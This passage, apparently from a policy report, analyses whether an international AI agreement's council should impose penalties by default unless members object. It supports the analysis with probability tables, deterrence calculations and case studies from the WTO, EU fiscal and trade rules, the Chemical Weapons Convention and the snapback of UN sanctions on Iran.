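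C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. If *r* objections stop a penalty under default approval, the chance that it takes effect is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *b*ᵏ × (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *r* − 1.

Suppose each member has a 50% chance of supporting a justified penalty, a 30% chance of objecting to it and a 20% chance of abstaining. For an unjustified penalty, the chances are 20%, 60% and 20%. These numbers are invented to represent a council whose members are cautious and vote partly on political grounds, but can still tell a good case from a bad one.

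| Rule for 15 members | Justified penalty takes effect | Unjustified penalty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval, 10 votes needed | 15.1% | 0.01% |
| More votes for than against, ignoring abstentions | 77.1% | 2.2% |
| Default approval, 8 objections needed | 95.0% | 21.3% |
| Default approval, 10 objections needed | 99.6% | 59.7% |
| Negative consensus | Nearly 100% | 99.95% |

Under ordinary approval, the council almost never penalizes an innocent member, but it rarely penalizes a guilty one either. If penalties instead take effect unless eight members object, the council usually penalizes the guilty but makes a moderate number of mistakes. Raising the threshold from eight objections to ten increases the rate of justified penalties by less than five percentage points and the rate of unjustified ones by 38. With a threshold of ten, the council blocks fewer than half of the bad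 recommendations, even though on average most of its members would object to them.

Ignoring abstentions (the second row) is a strong alternative to default approval. It solves much of the problem, and the council makes few mistakes because a proposal still has to win the vote.

### What the rule does for deterrence

With the figures used earlier (a detection chance of 0.6, a loss of $250 billion and a gain of $100 billion), *s* had to exceed 0.67. Ordinary approval gives only 0.151, so the council would have to threaten a loss of about $1.1 trillion to deter the same government. Default approval lowers the necessary loss to $175 billion if blocking a penalty takes eight objections, and to $167 billion if it takes ten, so requiring ten instead of eight adds very little.

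Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because a government has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. Let *f* be the chance that the secretariat wrongly recommends a penalty against a complying member, and *u* the chance that the council lets it through. Compliance then pays only if

(*d* × *s* − *f* × *u*) × *L* > *G*.

If *f* is above about 7%, the eight-objection rule gives a stronger incentive to comply than the ten-objection rule, even though it punishes slightly fewer guilty members. Below that, the ten-objection rule gives a slightly stronger incentive. A secretariat with good access to sites should keep its error rate below 7%, but one that relies on tips from rival intelligence agencies might not.

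### Members that vote together

These calculations assume that members decide independently, which governments seldom do, because they belong to alliances and trade votes. The accused will also ask governments that depend on it to object under default approval, rather than abstain as it asks them to under ordinary approval. The next table shows how often a justified penalty takes effect under other assumptions about how members behave.

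| How members vote | Ordinary, 10 needed | More for than against | Default, 8 objections | Default, 10 objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, as above | 15.1% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 99.6% |
| Everyone who would have abstained objects | 15.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| Three blocs of five | 50.0% | 56.0% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Six allies always object | 0% | 3.1% | 19.6% | 73.0% |

With three blocs, the two default rules are identical because both require two blocs to object to stop a penalty. An unjustified penalty would then pass 35.2% of the time. If the violator has six loyal allies, ordinary approval is impossible because at most nine members could vote for the penalty. Approval by a simple majority of votes cast also becomes much less likely. The best argument for default approval over ignoring abstentions is therefore that a powerful violator probably has a bloc.

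Blocs are also the main reason to prefer ten objections to eight. If the accused has three certain allies, the eight-objection rule still imposes a justified penalty 72% of the time, which is enough for the deterrence example. With four allies, the figure drops to 57%, which is too low. Under the ten-objection rule, the figure stays high enough with six allies but not with seven. Before choosing a threshold, drafters should count the votes that each leading state could rely on, and repeat the count when the council's membership changes.

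### More power for whoever recommends

Default approval changes how severe penalties are as well as how often they pass. Suppose the secretariat recommends a chip ban, and the fifteen members' preferred lengths range from one month to fifteen. Each member compares the recommendation with no ban and picks whichever is closer to its preference, so a member that wants six months will accept anything up to twelve.

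Under ordinary approval, the secretariat needs ten votes, so it has to satisfy the member that wants six months, and the longest ban it can get is twelve months. Under default approval, if it takes ten objections to block a ban, the secretariat only has to keep the member that wants ten months from objecting, so it can get twenty. If it takes eight objections, it can get sixteen. Under both default rules, the council could end up with a longer ban than any of its members wanted.

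Seng and Biesenbender use the same kind of model and conclude that the European Commission could propose stricter sanctions under reverse majority voting. Crombez and Vangerven (2014) model EU anti-dumping duties in *A Political-Economic Analysis of the Antidumping Procedure in the European Union* and find that the Commission gets the duty it likes best among those that a simple majority of members prefer to the status quo. In both models, members can accept or reject a recommendation but cannot amend it. If ten members could shorten the ban in the example, they would cut it to ten months, because the tenth member would not agree to anything shorter.

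A secretariat of engineers may not want long bans, but the more its recommendations determine the outcome, the harder governments will fight over who runs it.

### Arguments for the rule

The usual argument for default approval is that it makes the threat of penalties more credible. A violator that expects to find six friendly or frightened governments has little to fear under ordinary approval. If it needs ten governments to object openly, it has to take the threat seriously before it starts a training run, which is when deterrence has to work.

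Seng and Biesenbender also mention that in ordinary votes, a government judging another member may later be judged itself, so it has a reason to be lenient and expect leniency in return. Default approval does not remove that motive, but it makes leniency harder, because a lenient government has to object to a finding it may know to be true, and nine others have to do the same.

Default approval also reduces the concessions that supporters of a penalty have to make. Under ordinary approval, a coalition with nine of the ten votes it needs may concede almost anything to get the last one. Supporters don't need yes votes under default approval, so they no longer have to bargain for them. The accused can still buy objections, but it needs far more of them than the abstentions it needed under ordinary approval.

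Requiring ten votes to impose a penalty favours the accused party, because a breach goes unpunished if too few members agree. That is reasonable if most accusations are weak, but less so after inspectors have proved that a party trained a model above the limit.

### Arguments against it

Default approval can impose a penalty that nobody voted for. If nine members object and six say nothing, the penalty takes effect with nine votes against it and none in favour. A government would have trouble defending that at home, and the accused could easily attack it. Drafters could require at least five votes in favour as well as fewer than ten objections. On the earlier assumptions, a justified penalty would then pass 94.0% of the time and an unjustified one 15.8%, a better balance than under the plain eight-objection rule. The drawback is that the accused could again win by persuading members not to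 vote, though it would have to persuade eleven of the fifteen.

Governments also have to carry out the penalty. If the nine objectors keep selling chips to the violator, the penalty may have no practical effect. In the deterrence example, a loss of $250 billion that depended equally on all fifteen members would shrink to $100 billion if only six applied the penalty. Default approval would then have raised *s* but lowered *L*. The treaty can oblige objectors to apply the penalty, but the council may then need a second case against members that refuse.

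Governments may also pay less attention to the evidence under this rule. When a penalty needs ten votes to pass, somebody has to read the evidence and argue the case, but a busy foreign ministry can ignore a penalty that takes effect by default. If this inattention lowered each government's chance of objecting to an unjustified penalty from 0.6 to 0.4, the penalty would pass 96.6% of the time with the ten-objection rule and 78.7% with the eight-objection rule. Independent review of the evidence before the vote would help more here than changing the threshold.

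Some object on grounds of sovereignty that elected governments should make decisions this serious. In 2010 France's finance minister, Christine Lagarde, opposed automatic budget sanctions, saying "The fate of a country cannot be left in the hands of experts alone!" Seng and Biesenbender quote her at the head of their paper and reply, in effect, that reverse majority voting is not truly automatic, because members can still stop a sanction. That is a fair answer if members can realistically gather the objections, but it would be a poor one under negative consensus, where every member must object to stop a sanction.

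Seikel (2016) argues that the change of voting rule in the EU looked merely technical but shifted power from the member states to the Commission and altered the balance between market liberalisation and social regulation. The voting rule in an AI agreement could shift power in a similar way. If penalties take effect by default but lifting them takes ten votes, a mistaken penalty may remain in force after it has lost support. Penalties should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the secretariat recommends them again, which would give the members a new chance to object.

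The rule also carries a legal risk. The EU introduced it for budget sanctions through legislation, without changing its founding treaties. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'* (Palmstorfer, 2014) examines whether the method is compatible with those treaties. A new AI agreement can avoid this question by putting the rule in the text that parliaments ratify. *Article XIV* treats a fundamental change to voting procedures as an amendment that any party can reject, so the rule would then also be hard to weaken during a case.

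### How costs affect the threshold

How many objections to require depends partly on who bears the burden of the penalty. *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, a paper in economic theory, models a committee that considers randomly generated proposals until enough members approve one. Requiring unanimity causes too much delay, while requiring only a small majority lets poor proposals through. In this model, the best share of votes to require equals the chance that a given member gains more than average from the proposal.

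If one council member makes most of the world's chipmaking machines and would bear most of the cost of an embargo, its loss lowers the average so much that nearly every other member does better than average. Under the model, the best threshold is then a large majority. If the costs are spread evenly and the main benefit goes to a few neighbours that the violator threatens, fewer than half of the members do better than average, and a threshold below one half is best. Default approval unless ten members object is such a rule, because a penalty needs only six of the fifteen members to vote for it or stay silent.

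The model is only a loose guide, because a council handles one accusation at a time and does not search through random proposals. Still, it suggests that an agreement that makes penalties easy to approve should compensate the members that lose most by applying them. Compensation would also make those members more likely to apply the penalties.

### The clause and its choices

A clause for a council of fifteen might read:

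1. The secretariat shall send each recommended penalty to every council member on the day it publishes its finding.
2. The penalty shall take effect 30 days later unless two thirds of the members entitled to vote have objected in writing.
3. The accused party, and any party accused in the same case, may not vote.
4. Silence, absence and abstention do not count as objections, and the vote requires no quorum.
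5. Two thirds of the members entitled to vote may replace the penalty with a milder one from the same step of the penalty ladder.
6. The secretariat shall publish the number of objections and the reasons given, but not the names of the objectors.

Each of these provisions involves a choice that could go the other way.

The objection threshold is two thirds because some parties to an AI agreement would have dependable allies. A council without blocs should use a simple majority, accepting slightly less deterrence for far fewer mistakes. The threshold could also vary by step of the ladder, with ten objections needed to block a published finding or extra inspections, which do little harm if wrong, and eight to block a trade ban. This partly departs from the common practice of requiring more agreement for heavier penalties, since even the trade ban takes effect unless most members object.

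A 30-day objection period gives a foreign ministry time to read the evidence, consult its legislature and issue instructions, but it is too long for a forbidden training run that 1,000 H100s could finish in 12 days. An order to switch off chips needs a period of perhaps three days, which can be this short because the order is easy to reverse. The objection period should start on a date that no chair can postpone.

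Excluding the accused member from the vote removes one possible objection but leaves the thresholds unchanged. On a council with fourteen voters left, two thirds still rounds up to ten, and a simple majority is still eight. But a fixed number would cause trouble if several members were accused together. With five of them excluded, a threshold of ten objections would require every remaining member to object, which is negative consensus. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the remaining voters avoids this.

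If the clause counted objections as a share of the votes cast, silence would no longer count in favour of a penalty. Four objectors could defeat a penalty with one supporter while ten members stayed silent. Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, finds that counting everyone eligible, rather than only those who vote, protects majorities against strategic behaviour by minorities. Under ordinary approval, though, counting everyone would have defeated the suspension of Syria. A quorum would also undermine default approval, because the accused's allies could stay away from the meeting and claim that the deadline had never run.

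The power to amend limits the secretariat's advantage as the proposer. But if a small group could amend, it could replace every chip ban with a warning, and default approval would have little effect. The clause therefore requires the same two-thirds vote to amend a penalty as to block it, and the replacement must stay within the same step.

Whether to hold votes in secret is the hardest choice. A public vote forces governments to defend an objection to a proven breach, and their legislatures and voters have a good claim to know how they voted. But it also lets the accused demand an objection from every government that depends on it, see how each one voted, and punish those that stayed silent, which would move the council towards the second row of the bloc table. If the vote is secret, the accused can't verify that a government it bribed or threatened actually objected, unless the total reveals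 it. Secrecy also lets a powerful government condemn a violation in public while objecting to the penalty in private. Secret voting is probably better for a council with many small members that depend on the accused for trade, and public voting for one made up mainly of large states that can withstand the pressure.

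## What happened where measures were approved by default

The fifteen-member council in those calculations is hypothetical, but at least four real systems have had rules for default approval: the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Union, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN sanctions on Iran. The rules differ in who can start the process, how long objectors have to act, and how many are needed to stop the measure.

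| Measure | Who starts it | Time to object | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO ruling | A panel or the appeal judges, by issuing a report | 60 days for a panel report, 30 for an appeal report | Consensus against it or, for a panel report, an appeal |
| WTO retaliation | The country that won the case | 30 days after the loser's time to comply runs out | Consensus against it |
| EU budget fine | The European Commission | 10 days | A qualified majority of the other euro governments |
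| EU duty on subsidised imports | The European Commission | Until the committee votes | A qualified majority of member states |
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Any member state | 12 hours | Three quarters of the Executive Council |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Any state taking part in the nuclear deal | 30 days | A new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto |

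### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

Until 1995 trade disputes came under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A panel of experts reported on each complaint, and the report became binding only if every member accepted it, including the country that had lost. Losing countries accepted most reports anyway, partly because they expected to bring complaints of their own, but they blocked reports more often in the 1980s. Retaliation needed the same consensus, and GATT members authorised it only once in 47 years, for the Netherlands in 1952, in a dispute over American limits on dairy imports.

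The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed the rule. Members must adopt a panel report within 60 days unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it (Article 16.4). They must also adopt an appeal report within 30 days (Article 17.14) and grant a request for retaliation (Article 22.6) unless all of them agree to reject it. Rejection is almost impossible under this "negative consensus" because the winner would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor. WTO members have never rejected a report this way.

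GATT panels ruled against the European Community's banana import rules in 1993 and 1994, and the Community blocked both reports. It lost again under the WTO in 1997 and could not block that result. In 1999 the United States won the right to retaliate, and in 2001 the Community agreed to replace the rules.

WTO members have authorised retaliation in roughly a dozen disputes, out of more than 600 complaints. Most complaints end earlier, because the parties settle or the loser changes its rules. These are some of the best-known cases:

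| Dispute | Retaliation authorised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| European banana rules | $191 million a year for the United States (1999) | Europe agreed to new rules in 2001 |
| European ban on hormone-treated beef | $117 million a year for the United States (1999) | The ban stayed, but in 2009 Europe agreed to import more hormone-free beef |
| American tax breaks for exporters | $4 billion a year for the EU (2003) | European tariffs began in March 2004 and rose every month, and Congress repealed the tax breaks that October |
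| American cotton subsidies | A yearly sum set by formula for Brazil (2009) | The United States paid $147 million a year to a Brazilian cotton fund and changed its main subsidies only in 2014 |
| American origin labels on meat | About $1 billion a year for Canada and Mexico together (2015) | Congress repealed the labelling rule before any retaliation began |

The meat case fits the argument that threats work better than sanctions. Congress acted within two weeks of learning the amount, when everyone knew that nobody could stop the authorisation. The cotton case shows the weakness of fines, because the United States in effect bought permission to continue.

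*WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2024), a set of slides by WTO Chairs, claims a high rate of compliance in disputes that reach a ruling. Approval by default probably doesn't account for all of that compliance, because countries also obeyed most GATT rulings. Its clearest effect is on cases where a powerful loser would have used its GATT veto.

### Slow and limited retaliation

The WTO made retaliation nearly certain without making it fast or severe. Its rules allow 60 days for consultations, up to 12 months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of an appealed report, and normally no more than 15 months for the loser to comply. If the loser disputes the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator has 60 days to settle it. These limits add up to about 31 months, but many cases have taken much longer. The dispute over European subsidies to Airbus took 15 years.

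Article 22.4 also limits retaliation to the harm done. Arbitrators usually count that harm only from the end of the compliance period, so the violator keeps what it gained before then. In the deterrence condition, the chance of a penalty, *s*, is close to one after a ruling, but the loss, *L*, may be smaller than the gain, so a violation that takes more than two years to punish can still be profitable.

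The WTO's timetable and limit on damages are tolerable in trade because most violations are public laws that continue for years, and retaliation is meant to get the law changed. A forbidden training run may last twelve days, and there is no law to repeal afterwards. If an AI agreement copied the timetable and the limit along with the WTO's voting rule, the penalty for such a run would be light and would come late.

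One practical advantage of WTO retaliation is that the winning country's own customs officers apply it, so the penalty doesn't depend on countries that disagree with the ruling. But the winner must be large enough for the loser to notice, and Antigua, which had the right to retaliate by $21 million a year in the gambling case, was too small.

### How the veto came back

The WTO's Appellate Body has seven judges, three of whom hear each case. WTO members appoint the judges to four-year terms. The WTO text sets no special voting rule for appointments, so the ordinary rule in Article 2.4 applies, under which a single formal objection stops a decision.

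The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had one judge left, too few to hear a case, and that judge's term ended in November 2020. Most WTO members have supported a proposal to start filling the seats, but the United States has rejected it more than 80 times.

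Under Article 16.4, members cannot consider a panel report while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can therefore stop the case by appealing to a court that has no judges, which in practice gives it back the veto that the 1995 rules took away. Losing countries have done this with more than twenty reports. Indonesia did it in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

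American governments of both parties objected that the judges had invented obligations members had never accepted, treated past rulings as binding precedent and missed the 90-day limit for appeals. Many other members suspected that Washington mainly wanted to escape rulings against its anti-dumping duties. Both accounts may be true, and either way default approval made the judges' opinions much more consequential.

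The members could also correct rulings they disliked by adopting official interpretations of WTO agreements, a power only they hold. *Arrested norm development* points out that they never used it, even while the judges developed highly controversial interpretations of their own. An unwanted ruling took effect unless every member objected, and correcting it for the future required the support of three quarters of the members, whereas a single country could block the appointment of judges.

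Since 2020 the EU, China and several dozen other members have used a substitute, under which they promise in advance to send appeals to arbitrators. This can keep the rules working among members that want them, but it does not bind the United States, which disabled the original system and has not joined the substitute.

An AI agreement could avoid much of this with three short provisions. Judges and senior inspectors should stay in office until their successors take over. If members cannot agree on a successor by a fixed date, a vote or a draw from an approved list should decide. A finding should take effect if the appeal body has not ruled within a set time.

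### Budget fines that nobody recommended

The EU adopted default approval for budget sanctions in 2011, during the euro crisis. Member governments had promised to keep annual deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), but had repeatedly spared one another when they broke the promise. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) states that the Council, where national ministers vote, should play a limited role in decisions on sanctions.

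The regulation provides for three sanctions, each normally worth 0.2% of the country's GDP. The first is a deposit that earns interest, the second is a deposit that does not, and the third is a fine. Article 6 sets out the steps for a fine:

1. The Council decides that a country has not taken effective action to correct its deficit.
2. The country has 10 days to ask for leniency, and the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine.
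3. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within 10 days of the recommendation.
4. The same majority can change the amount instead.

Only countries that use the euro vote, and the accused country's vote does not count. For these decisions a qualified majority means 72% of the voting governments, representing 65% of their combined population.

Approval by default applies only to the last vote. The first step still needs a qualified majority in favour, so countries friendly to the accused can stop the case before anyone recommends a fine. The Commission can also recommend a reduced fine or none at all, either at the country's request or because of exceptional economic circumstances.

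Spain and Portugal tested the rule in July 2016, when the Council found that neither had done enough to reduce its deficit. A full fine would have cost Spain about €2 billion and Portugal about €360 million. Both asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economy and the reforms both countries had made. Press reports at the time said Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister and usually an advocate of strict rules, had telephoned commissioners to argue against a fine. In August the Council let the zero fines stand.

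Default approval made the Commission's lenient decision as hard to overturn as a fine would have been. The euro area then had 19 members, and all but Spain could vote. At least 13 of those 18 would have had to agree to overrule the Commission and make Spain pay, so a minority of strict governments could not do it. The rule had moved the decision from the ministers to the Commission, so pressure shifted to the Commission too.

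The Commission's reluctance extended beyond Spain and Portugal. In the same year, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it was patient with French deficits "because it is France". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites a 2020 staff review, which found that faster procedures and the new voting rule had increased the Commission's role, but that the Commission "had refrained from proposing financial sanctions".

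The size of the fine was part of the problem. Fining a government 0.2% of GDP for its deficit makes the deficit worse, and voters may blame the EU for the resulting cuts. In 2024 the EU lowered the amounts in the hope that the European Commission would use them. A fine can now be up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the country acts. In October 2025 the Commission proposed amending the 2011 regulation to delete both deposits and revise the fine.

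The European Parliament and the Council have since reached a deal on that proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council on reform*. One of the Parliament's negotiators said the deal did not change "the fiscal substance". The Council of the EU's *Fiscal Consistency Package* (2026) lists what appears to be the same deal on the 24 June agenda of the member states' ambassadors. The Commission may find smaller fines easier to recommend, but there is no evidence yet that it will do so.

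### Two fines under ordinary approval

The 2011 regulation has led to fines, though not through default approval. Under Article 8, the Council "may decide" to fine a government that misreports its deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence, so a fine needs a majority in favour. According to Parltrack, which follows EU legislation, the Commission opened the first investigation in July 2014, into health spending that the Spanish region of Valencia had failed to report. The Council fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015, and in 2018 it fined Austria €26.8 million over the accounts of the state of Salzburg.

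Ordinary approval produced two fines and default approval produced none, but the cases were too different to show that ordinary approval is the better rule. The Spanish fine was less than 1% of what Spain would have owed for its deficit. A regional administration had committed the breach, which was already over, so the national government lost little by accepting the fine. The Commission could also prove the breach from accounts and inspections, without judging the government's whole economic policy.

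Under Article 8, the accused country has the right to comment on every fact before the Commission proposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Those protections probably made the recommendation easier to defend. Setting a moderate penalty for a narrow, provable breach, such as a false chip declaration, may raise *s* more than changing the voting rule would.

### Electric cars from China

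The same Commission was much bolder with Chinese carmakers. After investigating for about a year, it proposed additional duties of up to 35.3% on battery-electric cars from China, which it said the Chinese government had subsidised. Member states voted in a closed committee on 4 October 2024. According to press reports, ten voted for the duties, five voted against, and twelve abstained.

The ten states that voted in favor represented about 46% of the EU's population. Ordinary approval would have required 15 states with 65% of the population, so the proposal would have failed on both counts. Under the rule for such duties, however, the Commission could go ahead unless a qualified majority voted against them. Germany, Hungary, Malta, Slovakia and Slovenia voted no, ten states fewer than needed to block the duties. The duties took effect on 30 October for five years.

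The twelve abstainers behaved much as the theory predicts. Spain had supported the duties in an advisory vote in July, but in September its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, visited China and publicly asked the EU to reconsider. Spain then abstained, which let the duties through without a Spanish vote against China, whose investment and pork market it wanted. Four days after the vote, China announced provisional measures against European brandy, most of which comes from France, a leading supporter of the duties.

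Governments that objected still had to apply the measure, because EU law binds their customs officers. Importers would also have noticed if Hamburg had charged a lower duty than Rotterdam. An AI agreement would lack courts and customs rules of this kind.

The duties cover only battery-electric cars, so Chinese manufacturers sent more plug-in hybrids to Europe. Some also planned factories inside the EU. The factories may suit Europe, but the switch to hybrids resembles an AI developer moving to a kind of chip or service that the penalty does not cover.

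The Commission was probably willing to act against Chinese carmakers partly because, unlike Spain and Portugal, they have no ministers in the Council and no voters who can turn against the EU. The staff of an AI agreement would be in a harder position, because they would usually be accusing a member that helps pay their salaries and elect their director.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

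The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest default of the four. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the accused member has no right to refuse. Under Article IX, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

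A request will therefore almost certainly lead to an inspection. Wasil and colleagues list challenge inspections among the organisation's core powers. Governments have accused one another of violations many times, but no member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997.

The likeliest explanation is the cost of asking. The default removes the Council as an obstacle, but one government must still make the accusation, reveal some of its evidence and accept the consequences. Suppose proof of a violation is worth *B* to the accuser, an inspection that finds nothing costs it *C* in embarrassment and retaliation, and *q* is the chance that inspectors find proof. Asking makes sense only if

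*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

If *B* is 10 and *C* is 20 (invented figures), *q* must exceed two thirds. Suppose an intelligence service is 90% sure that a site is illegal, but the host has a 40% chance of clearing it in time. Then *q* is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, which is below the threshold, so the government stays silent even though it is almost certain the site is illegal.

The timetable makes that worry realistic. The host learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. In those five days it can remove documents and equipment, though chemical traces are hard to eliminate. The host may also cover sensitive objects unrelated to chemical weapons. These rules protect legitimate secrets, and negotiators needed them to get the inspections accepted.

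An unsuccessful inspection also does more harm than no inspection, because the accused could present it as an acquittal and the next accuser would have less credibility. A government that requests an inspection must also expect others to demand inspections of its own laboratories. After years without a request, making one looks more dramatic, which raises *C* further.

Instead of requesting a challenge inspection, governments can take gentler steps, such as asking for clarification, raising a suspicion privately or inviting experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to their own territory. Britain invited OPCW experts after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. In Syria, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission from 2014 with the government's consent and without a challenge inspection.

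Some resistance is written into national law. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, so using that power would violate it. No case has tested this. Drafters of an AI agreement should expect legislatures to add similar clauses for military data centres, and should require members to submit their implementing laws for review before they can buy chips or receive other benefits.

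Perhaps the unused power still matters, because a government that knows others could demand an inspection may clear up a suspicion voluntarily. Nobody can measure how often that happens. But judging by the record, a default seems to do little good if one exposed party has to start the process. In an AI agreement, the technical staff should be able to order short-notice inspections, and should also carry out some at random so that an inspection is not automatically an accusation. Nobody incurs *C* when a visit is random. A five-day delay would be much too long, because an operator can stop a training job and delete its logs in minutes.

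### Sanctions on Iran that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections. The United States wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore included a "snapback". If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted, which the United States could veto.

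Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to. Adoption required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If no such resolution was adopted in time, six older sanctions resolutions applied again. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. The arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

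The first attempt failed because Council members disputed whether the United States was entitled to start the process. The United States had left the deal in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept complying at first, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. In August 2020 the United States announced a snapback anyway, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this, and the Council's president took no action. The United States insisted that the sanctions were back, but nearly everyone else ignored them, and the next American administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

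France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, made a second attempt on 28 August 2025. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations that June, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites soon afterwards. The timing mattered because the snapback would expire in October, when Russia was due to preside over the Council.

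The Council voted twice:

| Date in 2025 | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Continue the relief from sanctions | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September | Extend the deal and delay the sanctions by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for both resolutions, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Each resolution fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to defeat it. The nine governments that wanted sanctions could not have imposed new ones, however, because Russia and China would have vetoed them. The earlier sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

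The threat of sanctions seems to have had some effect before they returned. The three European governments offered to delay them if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the nuclear agency agreed on how to resume inspections. The Europeans thought this was too little and went ahead. Iran had warned that the return of sanctions would end the Cairo agreement, and it formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the agency's board passed another critical resolution. Iran withdrew its main concession once the threat was carried out, so a council should know whether it values the sanction or the concession more.

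### A penalty that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia and China had argued before the votes that the notification was invalid because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for resolving disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. On 18 October Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's role was over. Western governments held that the older sanctions were binding on every UN member.

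The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Turkey put the restored measures into their own law within days, but Russia and China did not. They could also obstruct enforcement inside the UN, because the older resolutions relied on a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Such committees decide by consensus, so any member can block a chair, an expert or a report. At the end of 2025, neither the committee nor the panel was working.

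The restored resolutions ban most arms sales to Iran, restrict its nuclear and missile trade, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. They do not ban buying Iranian oil, most of which goes to China. The United States had already been restricting Iran's oil trade for years with its own sanctions. It is therefore hard to isolate the snapback's effect on Iran's economy, and even harder to separate its effect on the nuclear programme from that of the bombing.

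The case supports default approval more as a way to get a decision than as a way to get results, because a text that prevents Russia from vetoing a sanction still cannot make Russia apply it. The snapback's dependence on the Security Council would also be hard to reproduce. Bremmer (2026), in *Middle powers and the struggle in a US–China world*, judges that the United States, China and Russia still have considerable power to resist deeper reforms there. They agreed in 2015 to a rule aimed at Iran, and they would also have to agree to any similar rule that could be used against them.

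A snapback in an AI agreement would work best if it withdrew a benefit. If China gained access to advanced chips by accepting inspections, the old export controls could return automatically unless the council voted to keep the access open. The exporting countries would apply the controls, so it would matter little if China refused to recognise the decision. The clause should name the states that may trigger the snapback and end that right when a state withdraws, which would have settled the 2020 dispute. It should also provide that the countdown continues during any dispute over the notification.

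### Where the resistance goes

In all four institutions, default approval removed the intended veto. It cannot explain everything that followed, because the institutions differ in much more than their voting rules. Opponents also looked for another point where a few votes, or one telephone call, could stop the penalty. They found it in appointments at the WTO, at the Commission in the budget cases, and in the sanctions committee and national enforcement in the case of Iran. For challenge inspections, the obstacle was finding a government willing to request one.

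Drafters should therefore list every point, from the first suspicion to the last customs check, at which somebody has to agree to a penalty. Changing the rule for one vote helps only if the remaining points are harder to block than that vote was. For example, a penalty with *s* at 0.95 in the council has an overall chance of only 0.38 if the staff recommend it half the time and the exporters apply it in 80% of cases.

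The budget cases also suggest a change to the model clause. Once a finding of breach stands, the secretariat should have to recommend at least the minimum penalty for that step of the ladder. Any lower recommendation should need ordinary approval, by a public two-thirds vote of the council. Governments could still be lenient, but they would have to collect the votes themselves, and the staff could truthfully tell a minister who called that the decision was not theirs.

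## Running a case from alleged breach to decision

Under default approval, a careless recommendation is almost as hard to stop as a careful one, so the steps around the vote have to catch mistakes. The table lists nine steps, the main choice at each, and a sign that the step is failing.

| Step | Main choice | What speaks for each option | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tips from anyone, or only from inspectors and parties | Open tips bring in whistleblowers; a closed list keeps out rumours | Breaches reach the press before the secretariat |
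| Preliminary finding | Public or confidential | Publicity makes a case hard to bury; secrecy spares an innocent state | Drafts wait months for a signature |
| Access request | Hours of notice or days | Short notice protects evidence; long notice protects military secrets | Inspectors find wiped machines |
| Reply by the accused | In writing only, or with a hearing | Writing is quicker; a hearing lets experts ask questions | Every case gets an extension |
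| Recommendation | Fixed minimum or free choice | A minimum resists lobbying; free choice suits unusual cases | Powerful states get warnings, weak ones get bans |
| Objection period | Three days or thirty | Three days can stop a training run; thirty let ministries read the file | Few governments open the file |
| Entry into force | The same day everywhere, or after national laws | A single date leaves no gaps; national laws hold up better in court | Exports continue after the date |
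| Review | Of the facts, or only of the procedure | Reviewing facts corrects more mistakes; reviewing procedure is faster | Appeals outlast the penalties |
| Lifting | On a fixed date, or once the state complies | A date prevents forgotten penalties; conditions keep up the pressure | Penalties outlast a clean inspection |

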